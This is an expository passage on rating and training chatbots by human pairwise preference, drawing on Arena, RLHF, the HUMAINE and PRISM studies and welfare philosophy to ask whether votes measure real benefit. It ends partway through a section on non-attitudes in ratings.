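# Human preference as a standard for evaluating AI: aggregation, accuracy and real benefit

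## How AI systems are rated by human preference

Human preference evaluation rates AI systems by showing people two outputs for the same request and asking which is better. Each judgment, including a tie, is called a pairwise comparison. A statistical model can convert thousands of these comparisons into a preference score for each system, a number used to rank it against the others. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use pairwise comparisons both to rank finished systems and to train new ones. Both uses treat people's choices as a measure of quality, so the scores are useful only to the extent that people prefer the better output.

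### One vote on Arena

The best-known public ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. Anyone can vote, and voters are unpaid.

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, a request that Nathan Lambert put to two commercial chatbots in February 2025 in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models. The site picks two models from its pool and shows their poems side by side without naming the models. The visitor clicks the poem they like better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, describes two more buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", and a visitor who can't decide may keep chatting with the same pair until they prefer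 one. The site reveals which models wrote the poems only after the vote. It then draws a new pair for the next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026.

Hiding the models' names matters because people have favourites. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names are revealed, as well as votes from the site's other comparison mode, in which users choose the models themselves. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that named a model or its maker.

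*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from the first week, with an open model called Vicuna-13B in first place. By January 2024 the site had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, put the total in June 2026 at more than 82 million votes, with over 10 million visitors a month. Each leaderboard uses far fewer votes than that, because people on the site compare images, videos, web searches and web pages as well as text. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, and Vicuna-13B was 393rd.

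### Why ask for a preference

Most tests of AI systems use questions with correct answers, and a program counts how many the system got right. But a request for a goldfish poem, a condolence letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon has no correct answer. Zheng and colleagues turned to human voters because it is very hard to write a program that grades such responses. Chiang and colleagues add that for many complex tasks nobody can establish a correct answer, and that fixed test questions can leak over time into the data developers use to train their models.

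People use marks out of ten differently, so one person's seven may be another's nine, and Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to hold a crowd of users to one grading standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls comparison "often easier and more reliable than absolute scoring". The experiment behind most later work supports a slightly narrower claim. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found comparisons easier for people in some domains.

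Christiano and colleagues, who worked on simulated robots and video games, needed a way to tell a machine what they wanted it to do. To train a robot to scramble an egg, for example, a programmer would have to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to score good scrambling high and everything else low. Hardly anyone could write that formula, but nearly everyone can recognise a scrambled egg, so the researchers relied on human judgments instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated agent, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the clips equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A program fitted a scoring formula to these choices, the agent trained to score well on it, and contractors then compared new clips of the agent. Each comparison took three to five seconds on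 average, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

Some of the tasks had a true score, such as the points in an Atari game, which the researchers hid from the agent and later used to check whether people's choices had led it to the intended behavior. On most of these tasks, they had. The backflip had no score, so the evidence for it was video. Chatbot answers mostly lack a true score too, and they are also harder to judge. Anyone can see whether a robot landed on its feet, but a person who asks about a drug interaction usually asks because they don't know the answer.

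### From comparisons to training

Researchers later carried the method over to language models, where it goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number, higher for answers that people would tend to prefer. Developers often build it out of a language model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, by removing the final layer, which produces words, and fitting a layer that produces a single number. The reward model can rate far more answers than people could ever read, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score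 highly. Written out, they look for the version $\pi$ of the chatbot that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, averaged over the chatbot's answers. The KL term measures how far those answers have drifted from those of the starting version, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\beta$ sets how much drift the developers accept in return for reward. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes.

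Ranking and training also affect each other. In June 2025 LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models, and the company shares part of its data with those developers. If votes measure the wrong thing, the error can affect the models as well as their rankings.

### Order and amount

A vote for one goldfish poem over the other ranks the two, but it doesn't record whether the reader found them almost equal or found one delightful and the other dreadful. A measure that also captures how much better one option is than another is usually called utility. It gives each option a number for how good it is for one person, and the gaps between the numbers are meaningful. Chiang and colleagues note that the statistics they use could handle degrees of preference, but Arena's buttons only let voters make a choice.

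The gap between two preference scores measures how predictably people choose one answer over the other, not how much more it benefits them. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of seven points means that it should win about 51 of every 100 comparisons with the runner-up. Christiano and colleagues likewise treat the gap between two rewards as an estimate of the chance that a person picks one clip over the other. If two answers are identical except that one has a glaring typo, nearly everyone picks the clean one, so the gap is wide even though nobody is much better off. The gap can also be zero when the choice matters a great deal. Readers who can't tell which of two answers is right about whether a certain chest pain calls for an ambulance may split evenly, though the right answer could save the life of someone having a heart attack.

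The scores have no natural zero. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. A score of 1,527 means only that people prefer the model to those with lower scores. When Vicuna-13B ranked first in 2023, it was ahead of eight other models, most of them poor by later standards.

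This may do little harm in a league table, because readers mostly want the order, but training also depends on the size of the scores. In an idealised case analysed by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly scores affect the result, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a chatbot initially gives two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical link between scores and win rates, training with $\beta$ at 1 makes the chatbot give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. With $\beta$ at 10, it gives A 98% of the time and B only 2%, even though people's preferences are the same.

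### What a vote might show

A person might ask two chatbots to review a plan for a café. One praises the plan, and the other points out that the budget leaves out three months' rent. If the person votes for the praise, the vote records what they preferred at that moment. This may differ from their idealised preference, the philosophical term for what they would want if they were informed, clear-headed and reflective. Whether the advice benefits them is a separate question, because that depends on whether the rent really is missing and whether they do anything about it. Even after careful thought, people can prefer the advice that turns out worse for them.

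For the goldfish poem, a reader's quick pick, considered view and actual benefit hardly differ, because such a poem mostly offers enjoyment, and the reader is the authority on that. A vote is weaker evidence of benefit when more of an answer's value depends on later consequences. Arena's voters decide early. Conversations in the data that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange.

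*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how people's preference for an AI's output can differ from its usefulness to them. The study applied RLHF to explanations meant to help people judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. The researchers trained a reward model on 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people. The training succeeded by the standard of preference, as people chose the new explanations over untrained ones 62.2% of the time in 550 trials. Yet the new explanations often contained cues that suggested a human author when an AI had written the text, a problem the preference results did not reveal. This doesn't seem to be because people simply liked such cues, since in the original comparisons they had picked the explanation that leaned more towards AI authorship 50.8% of the time, close to chance.

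Arena has linked its votes to people's preferences, their values and benefit to humanity. LMArena wrote in 2025 that its leaderboard shows which models people "genuinely prefer". A year later, Angelopoulos thanked voters for guiding AI towards their values and described the company's evaluations as ensuring that models "benefit humanity". The votes are direct evidence of what people picked, but claims about values or benefit need further argument or data.

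Angelopoulos also likens voting on Arena to democracy, which raises the question of whether many people's preferences can be combined into one meaningful measure. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard RLHF treats conflicting judgments as noise around a right answer that everyone shares. But when people actually want different things, fitting a reward model amounts to choosing a collective preference for them, and the fitting method determines whose preferences prevail.

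A measure that combines people's votes well may still not track what is good for them. If the voters agree completely, combining their votes is trivial, but they could all be wrong about the same drug interaction. Conversely, even if every voter picks exactly what benefits them, a single score can be a poor summary of ten million people with different needs.

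## Deciding what a preference is evidence of

Anyone who uses votes to find out which chatbot is better for people needs a view about how people's choices relate to their good. Philosophers and economists have long studied what is good for people, which they call well-being or welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, which excludes things like money that are good only for what they bring, and sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists think that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as health or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists think that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, which economists usually put in terms of preferences. If desire theorists are right, votes look like a fairly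 direct measure of value.

### Getting what you want

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, being well off consists in getting what you prefer. Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that a preference counts as satisfied if the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels any pleasure about it.

Even if the theory is true, a vote is often a guess about which answer will satisfy a preference. Suppose a woman asks two chatbots whether her two medicines are safe together, and votes for the answer that says yes. She wants to avoid a dangerous combination, so if that answer is wrong, she has voted for something that doesn't give her what she wants.

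Some economists don't decide what a preference is evidence of. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, criticises a formula on which one policy is better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it. The simplest reading of a chatbot leaderboard applies the same formula to answers instead of policies.

The best argument for the theory is that it respects each person's own view of their good. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Voorhoeve quotes, calls the good on this view "an empty basket" that each individual fills according to their own considered evaluations. A government that adopts the theory can try to improve the lives of nuns, gamblers and marathon runners without deciding who lives best. A company with users in every country is in a similar position. If one user wants a blunt two-line answer and another wants a warm one with background,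 the company seems to have no basis for calling either of them wrong.

### Where preference and welfare come apart

People prefer things that are bad for them when they have the facts wrong. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, gives the example of someone who reaches for a drink without knowing that it contains arsenic. Preferences can also be bad without any factual mistake. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a cheap and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes intense pain on withdrawal. An addict who takes it every morning satisfies a strong desire each time, so a simple count of satisfied desires favours addiction. A product that creates a craving and then satisfies it would also score well on that count.

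Deprivation can also shrink what people want. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Schulz defines such adaptive preferences as wants that people have changed to fit what the world has given them. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen made this a central objection to measuring welfare by preference. People who have gone without schooling or medical care for long enough may stop asking for them, and a government that looked only at their wants would conclude that they lacked nothing. Similarly, someone who has only ever had bad legal advice may happily vote for advice that is slightly less bad.

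Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that adaptation is harder to deal with than ignorance. When people change their minds because they have learned something, there is a reason to trust the later preference, but when they adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. People also change their preferences on purpose, for example by practising an art until they enjoy it. Voorhoeve argues that this weakens the empty-basket defence, because people care about which preferences they have as well as about satisfying them.

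Other preferences have little to do with the life of the person who holds them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. The stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit has got what he wanted, but his own life seems to have gone no better. Fumagalli acknowledges that defenders of the theory disagree about such cases.

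Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) attacks the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. It distinguishes sympathy from commitment, in a passage reproduced in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). You feel sympathy if knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, in which case helping them may help you too. You have a commitment if the knowledge leaves you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that the difference is a person's reason for choosing, not how much they expect to gain. Someone who sees only the choice therefore can't tell which motivated it. Sen wanted to replace the single preference ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. For example, a person might have one ranking by self-interest and another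 by conscience, and think it better to act on the second.

Votes on chatbots probably involve more commitment than most consumer choices. Some of Arena's unpaid voters presumably want to give other people an honest verdict. A restaurant owner might ask for ten fake reviews and then vote for the chatbot that refused to write them, because fake reviews are wrong, even though they would have brought in customers. That vote looks the same as one from someone who simply liked the refusal.

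### Taking the mistakes out

The usual fix is to count only idealised preferences. The economist John Harsanyi defined these as the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts and in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. The philosopher Peter Railton refined the idea by asking what the idealised person would want for their actual self. This matters for advice, because a fully informed version of someone with chest pain already knows whether it's a heart attack and doesn't need a chatbot's answer, but can still have a firm view about which answer their frightened, uninformed self should read.

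Critics doubt that the idealised person is a good guide. David Sobel argued that it is misguided to hope to assess welfare from a fully informed vantage point. One difficulty is that some knowledge comes only from living a certain way, and nobody can take in every possible life at once and remain the same judge. Connie Rosati objected that an actual person might not recognise the fully informed one as an authority. If a version of you that had lived a thousand lives advised you to join a monastery, you could reasonably doubt that the advice was based on your good rather than its own.

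Other critics think that idealisation relies on an unstated theory of the good. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions distort a choice, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that nothing in a preference ranking settles this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to how idealisation models people. Economists who "purify" choices of error treat each person as having an inner rational agent with stable preferences that can be uncovered, a model these critics find psychologically and philosophically problematic.

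Fumagalli drops the standard of a fully informed person and defends a more modest one, based on how informed and how consistent preferences are. An evaluator can then favor a better-informed choice over a worse-informed one without describing a perfect chooser. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss, and experiments show that people tend to revise such choices when they notice them. Fumagalli's main example is a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It counts one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with features of the setting that don't affect welfare, the method doesn't rank the options, unless the person has demonstrably misread them.

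That method transfers quite well to chatbot answers. If a user picks whichever of two answers appears on the left, their votes are no evidence of which is better for them. If they picked an answer because they thought its sources were real, and the sources are invented, the evaluator can set the vote aside, but somebody has to look up the sources first. To learn which answer the woman with two medicines would prefer if informed, an evaluator must first find out whether the medicines interact, and after that her vote adds almost nothing. Informed preference is still useful where the facts leave a question open, such as how much risk she is willing to accept for pain relief.

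### Preference as a sign of welfare

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones, doesn't constitute well-being. But preferences can be evidence of well-being, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Hausman and McPherson (2009) say in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that we can trust this evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Hersch separates this into three conditions: the chooser has true beliefs about the options, is competent to judge which of them promotes their well-being, and chooses with that aim.

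Suppose a tenant asks two chatbots how to get a deposit back from a landlord. One cites a law and tells the tenant to sue. The other suggests a polite letter with photographs of the flat. If the law doesn't exist, the tenant is choosing between a letter and a hopeless lawsuit without knowing it, even though both answers are on the screen in full. For advice, having true beliefs about the options means knowing roughly what will happen if you follow each answer, and very few people who need the advice know that.

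Being competent to judge is separate from knowing whether the answers are accurate. Even if both answers are accurate and the tenant knows it, the tenant still has to weigh the money against months of worry, and may overrate the pleasure of beating the landlord in court. Judging well is easiest when the effects are immediate and familiar, as with a goldfish poem.

The condition about aims fails more often than it might seem. The tenant may vote for the letter because it's fairer to the landlord. Or the voter may be a visitor who typed the question to test the models and whose welfare doesn't depend on the answer. Hersch's example is a smoker who knows that quitting would be better but carries on out of weakness of will. A student who votes for the finished essay, knowing that hints would teach them more, is in much the same situation.

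Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when the conditions fail. An evaluator therefore needs to check the conditions, but it isn't obvious how to do so without already knowing what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Hersch points out that nobody needs to consult people's choices when a platitude settles the matter, and that there is often no platitude for the cases where choices would be useful.

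Hersch's charitable reading is that evaluators use clear cases to learn when people choose well, then trust their choices in similar cases that are unclear. Christiano and colleagues did something like this when they checked contractors' choices against hidden Atari scores. The weak point is deciding which cases are similar, since people who reliably spot code that crashes may be bad at spotting code that runs perfectly but leaks passwords.

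Two further objections accept Hausman's general approach. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that self-interested preferences still have to be shown to be reliable enough. Hersch adds that other measures, including life satisfaction surveys and life expectancy figures, can meet similar standards. When these measures conflict with people's choices, Hausman's account gives no reason to favour the choices. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants votes to be the only measure of a chatbot, but less so for an evaluator who also checks whether the tenant got the deposit back. Experiments can test whether votes predict such results.

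### Choices that no scale settles

A voter can meet all of Hausman's conditions and still have no preference to report. The philosopher Ruth Chang has written about hard choices, in which each option is better in some way and neither seems better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. On a smaller scale, a man might ask whether to leave his job to care for his father, and get one answer that comforts him and another that lays out what he would give up.

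It would be natural to call the two answers equally good, but there is a simple way to test that. Call them $A$ and $B$, and let $A^+$ be answer $A$ with a small improvement, such as a useful phone number. If a number $u$ measured how good each answer was for him, then

$$u(A)=u(B)\ \text{ and }\ u(A^+)>u(A)\ \text{ would give }\ u(A^+)>u(B).$$

He should now prefer $A^+$ to $B$. If he agrees that the phone number is an improvement and still can't choose, he didn't value the original answers equally, and giving each answer a single number can't describe his view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people had such gaps. One of their remedies is to give each option a range instead of a single number. In the simplest version, one option beats another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

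Arena has no button for a preferential gap. The man can press "tie", which would treat the answers as equal, or choose an answer more or less arbitrarily. For many requests this won't matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is reasonable where people usually know how to make the trade-off, such as quality against cost when buying groceries or correctness against length in maths homework. An overall score for a general chatbot is harder to defend, because it puts maths homework and the case of the father on one scale.

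### Norms and thick values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop treating preferences as the target. Companies ask the paid annotators who supply training data which response follows the instructions better, or which is more truthful or less harmful. They argue that an annotator who answers is applying a standard, as a dog-show judge does when awarding a prize to a spaniel they wouldn't want to own. They call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. On their view, RLHF already trains models towards standards, and people who use it misdescribe it when they speak of satisfying preferences.

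The standard should then fit the system's role, and for a general chatbot they propose the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants. When the user faces a hard choice, it explains the options and leaves the decision to them. It gives the user's values room to change without manipulating the user, and it may refuse to help harm others. Users could easily vote against several of these virtues, and the man with the ailing father, for example, may well prefer a chatbot that tells him what to do.

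The argument fits Arena less well than it fits paid annotation, because Arena doesn't hold its voters to one standard. A vote there may reflect a judgment of quality, personal taste or both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate the standards for it, and they give an example of why counting preferences isn't enough. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answer is some evidence of their immediate welfare, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should generate the stories, and one could argue for giving the copyright holders a veto. Likewise, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on their majority view won't learn to avoid it.

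In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues made a related proposal, which they call "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes something as well as evaluating it. "Honest" is thick, because it describes what a person is like, while "good" is thin. A preference is thinner still, since it only ranks one option above another. When someone puts career before relationships, the ranking looks the same whether the cause is ambition or family pressure. Edelman and colleagues want records that include people's reasons, so that a system can tell a value from a passing taste or an addiction.

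Edelman and colleagues' main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. In a preference survey, people would say which recommendation they favour, and they would probably disagree. In the interview, they say what they would pay attention to in choosing the words, perhaps whether the words are kind or supportive. The method counts a criterion as a value only if it matters for more than its consequences. Edelman and colleagues compare thick models to a grammar, which constrains the form of a sentence and leaves its content open. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

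### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a defender of preferences can make this charge against any proposal that doesn't take people's votes at face value. Friedman, in *Should Irrational Preferences Count?*, describes the usual rule in economics as accepting the values people express in their behaviour, without asking what they ought to want. If we drop that rule, someone has to decide what people ought to want. For chatbots, this is likely to be a company, which may interpret users' real values in a way that suits its business.

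The comparison with grammar doesn't fully answer this. Edelman and colleagues mention acquiring wealth as a goal that a process might exclude, because wealth merely serves other ends. Someone who wants to be rich for its own sake could fairly complain that the form has no space for that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues face a similar problem with their negotiated standards. Where real agreement is missing, they would allow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which brings back the difficulty about the authority of idealised people. They reply that it's far easier to agree on a few norms than on one scale for ranking all outcomes. That seems right for basic rules, since people who disagree about religion can agree that a chatbot shouldn't invent a dosage.

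A defender can add that better-informed preferences already cover many of the cases that trouble critics. Edelman and colleagues worry about people trapped in compulsive scrolling, but a person who scrolls until two in the morning and wishes they didn't has a preference against it, which an evaluator could discover by asking the next day. This reply doesn't apply to people who have adapted so well to a poor situation that they have no such wish.

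The charge of paternalism is stronger when an evaluator overrides a user's goal than when they correct a user's belief. Marking down an answer for a false statement about medicines is hardly paternalistic, because it serves the goal the user already had. Marking down a flippant answer that a user enjoyed, because the evaluator thinks people should want seriousness, replaces the user's goal with the evaluator's. Training the flippancy out is also more paternalistic than ranking the chatbot lower, because it removes an option that people could otherwise still choose.

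### Three ways to read a score

A preference score can be read in three ways, and each calls for different checks. On one reading, being preferred is what makes an answer better. Votes can then be insincere or miscounted, but a sincere vote can't be wrong. This is plausible for poems about goldfish, but much less so for questions about medicines, where the voters themselves would say they wanted the true answer.

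Whether the score is evidence of value depends on Hausman's conditions, and more votes don't help if the voters share a mistake. An evaluator who treats scores as evidence of value has to say which requests voters can judge, and then compare their votes with evidence other than votes.

The last possibility is to treat voting as a fair way to settle a disagreement. Hersch notes that a democratic government should enact the will of the people, which gives it a reason to do what its citizens prefer that is separate from their well-being. When users want incompatible things from one chatbot, such as more or less swearing by default, somebody has to choose, and a vote may be the fairest method even if neither side is mistaken. Whether a vote is fair depends on who may vote, how much each vote counts and whether the losing side has reason to accept the result. Arena's comparison of itself with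 democracy fits this reading best, but its voters are whoever visits the site, and nobody has asked the models' other users whether they accept that electorate.

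## Choosing who judges and what they are asked

### Which people

Arena doesn't choose its voters, which makes votes cheap and plentiful, but nobody knows how closely the voters resemble other chatbot users. The alternative is to recruit people by quota and pay them. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this on a large scale for the HUMAINE project. All three work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

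The participants were 23,404 people in the US and the UK, recruited from 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belonged to three groups and could take part once for each. Participants picked their own topics and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they compared the models on task performance and reasoning, on communication style, on conversational flow, and on trust, ethics and safety. Then they chose an overall winner. They could call a tie on any of these five questions. Their 119,890 judgments covered 28 models and came from about 24,000 conversations. At £9 an hour and a typical 15 minutes per conversation, participants' pay alone would have been about £54,000.

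The researchers recruited similar numbers from groups of very different sizes, so the raw votes don't represent either country. They corrected for this with census figures. For each model they estimated a general score, $\theta$, and an adjustment for how much more or less each group liked it. With age as the only characteristic, the corrected score would be

$$\theta_{\text{pop}}=\theta+\sum_{g}w_g\,u_g,$$

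where $u_g$ is the adjustment for age group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the population. Suppose a model's score is 0.4 higher among people under 35, 0.4 lower among people over 55 and unchanged in between. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, the adjustments cancel out. If 28% of adults are under 35 and 38% are over 55, the corrected score is 0.04 lower.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age was the largest source of disagreement. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Chance can't easily explain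 why age matters so much more, because the 22 groups were of broadly similar size, so chance should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally. Chance does move individual ranks, especially in the lower part of the table, where many models' scores overlap.

An evaluator can detect a badly chosen set of judges by recounting the votes with weights that match the census. If the ranking changes, it depended on who voted. This check requires knowing who the voters are, and Arena's voters are anonymous. Weighting also corrects only for recorded characteristics. Petrova and colleagues didn't weight by education or gender, and a 70-year-old who does paid studies online may be unlike most 70-year-olds.

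Their participants also came from only two countries. The earlier PRISM dataset drew on 1,500 people from 75 countries, who in 2023 wrote down what they wanted from AI and then rated answers from up to four models at a time (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Even this sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

### One ranking or one for each person

Individuals may disagree even more than age groups do, so a single leaderboard might suit hardly anyone. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of the 115 people in an early Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. They then correlated each personal ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users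 were below 0.1. With Elo, a chess rating method that updates scores after every vote, it was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard misleads most users about which model to choose.

The votes are probably too few to support this. These users had submitted 59 different queries on average, and the dataset covers 20 models. At one vote per query, a typical model would appear in about six of a person's votes, and a model that won all six would have no finite Bradley–Terry score. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 can't reflect people's tastes and more likely reflects how each method performs with very little data. One could test this by simulating 115 users who all share the aggregate taste, giving each 59 votes, and seeing how low the correlations fall.

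A larger analysis, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), found real but more modest differences between people. It used 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what users value and how much their tastes vary, then simulated giving different users different models. The best model for the average user, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not the best for 53% of users. Even so, users who got one model matched to their tastes would prefer its answers only 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no gain. Picking the best of ten finished answers for each user and request raised this to 65%.

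Kirk and colleagues trained one version of a small open model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also learned each participant's own preferences. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to both versions without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original model and the personalized version 5.8 points above it, so training on everyone's ratings accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

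These results are compatible if people's tastes differ but take many votes to learn. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, 40 votes from a user closed 58% of the gap between knowing only the request and also knowing the user's tastes. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations. For most people, the aggregate ranking is probably a better guide than a ranking computed only from their own few dozen votes.

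### Which prompts

Evaluators can let judges write their own prompts or give everyone the same ones. Judges' own prompts are closer to how they use chatbots, and judges are more likely to know and care about the subjects they choose. But each prompt on Arena gets only one vote, as Fradkin and colleagues note. If a voter prefers the shorter of two answers about tax, nobody learns whether another voter would have agreed. Fixed prompts allow several people to judge the same pair of answers, so evaluators can separate differences between people from differences between prompts.

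When participants choose their own topics, they can also miss the subject an evaluator cares about. HUMAINE participants declared a tie in 65% of their comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of their overall verdicts. Either the models were about equally safe or the conversations gave people little to judge. Most conversations were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and comparing two chatbots' lasagne recipes will seldom show which chatbot is more ethical. A very high tie rate on one question suggests that the prompts don't suit it. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios for qualities such as safety and ethics.

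The PRISM researchers left some conversations open and asked participants to devote others to their values or to a controversial subject. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that what people rewarded changed with the instructions. In controversial conversations, raters penalised refusals less and gave less weight to how closely an answer stuck to the prompt. The mix of prompts therefore affects a ranking much as the mix of voters does. Cautious models would do better on a leaderboard with many controversial prompts, even if the voters were the same.

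### Which question

Asking for an overall winner gets a clear answer but hides the reasons for it. In HUMAINE, xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second for the flow of conversation and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Someone choosing a model to check contracts, or a developer deciding what to fix, would want to know these separate rankings.

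People understand the words in separate questions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking the same people again won't expose the problem, because each of them may apply their own meaning consistently. An evaluator has to interview people about how they read the question, or check whether groups interpret it differently.

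The form of the answer can also change which model people appear to prefer. Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank four models after the same conversations. The highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' behaviour was a much weaker guide to their favourite. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched the one they rated or ranked highest in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

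Evaluators also have to decide whether people may decline to choose. In Fradkin and colleagues' Arena data, 17% of votes were ties and 15% were "both bad". Without those options, nearly a third of the votes would have been choices the voter didn't want to make. Allowing ties makes a ranking slower to settle, though, because a tie reveals less about which model people prefer.

### Whether there is a preference to report

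People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time, and such answers became known as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in ratings of AI. One participant in the PRISM dataset saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's standard greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

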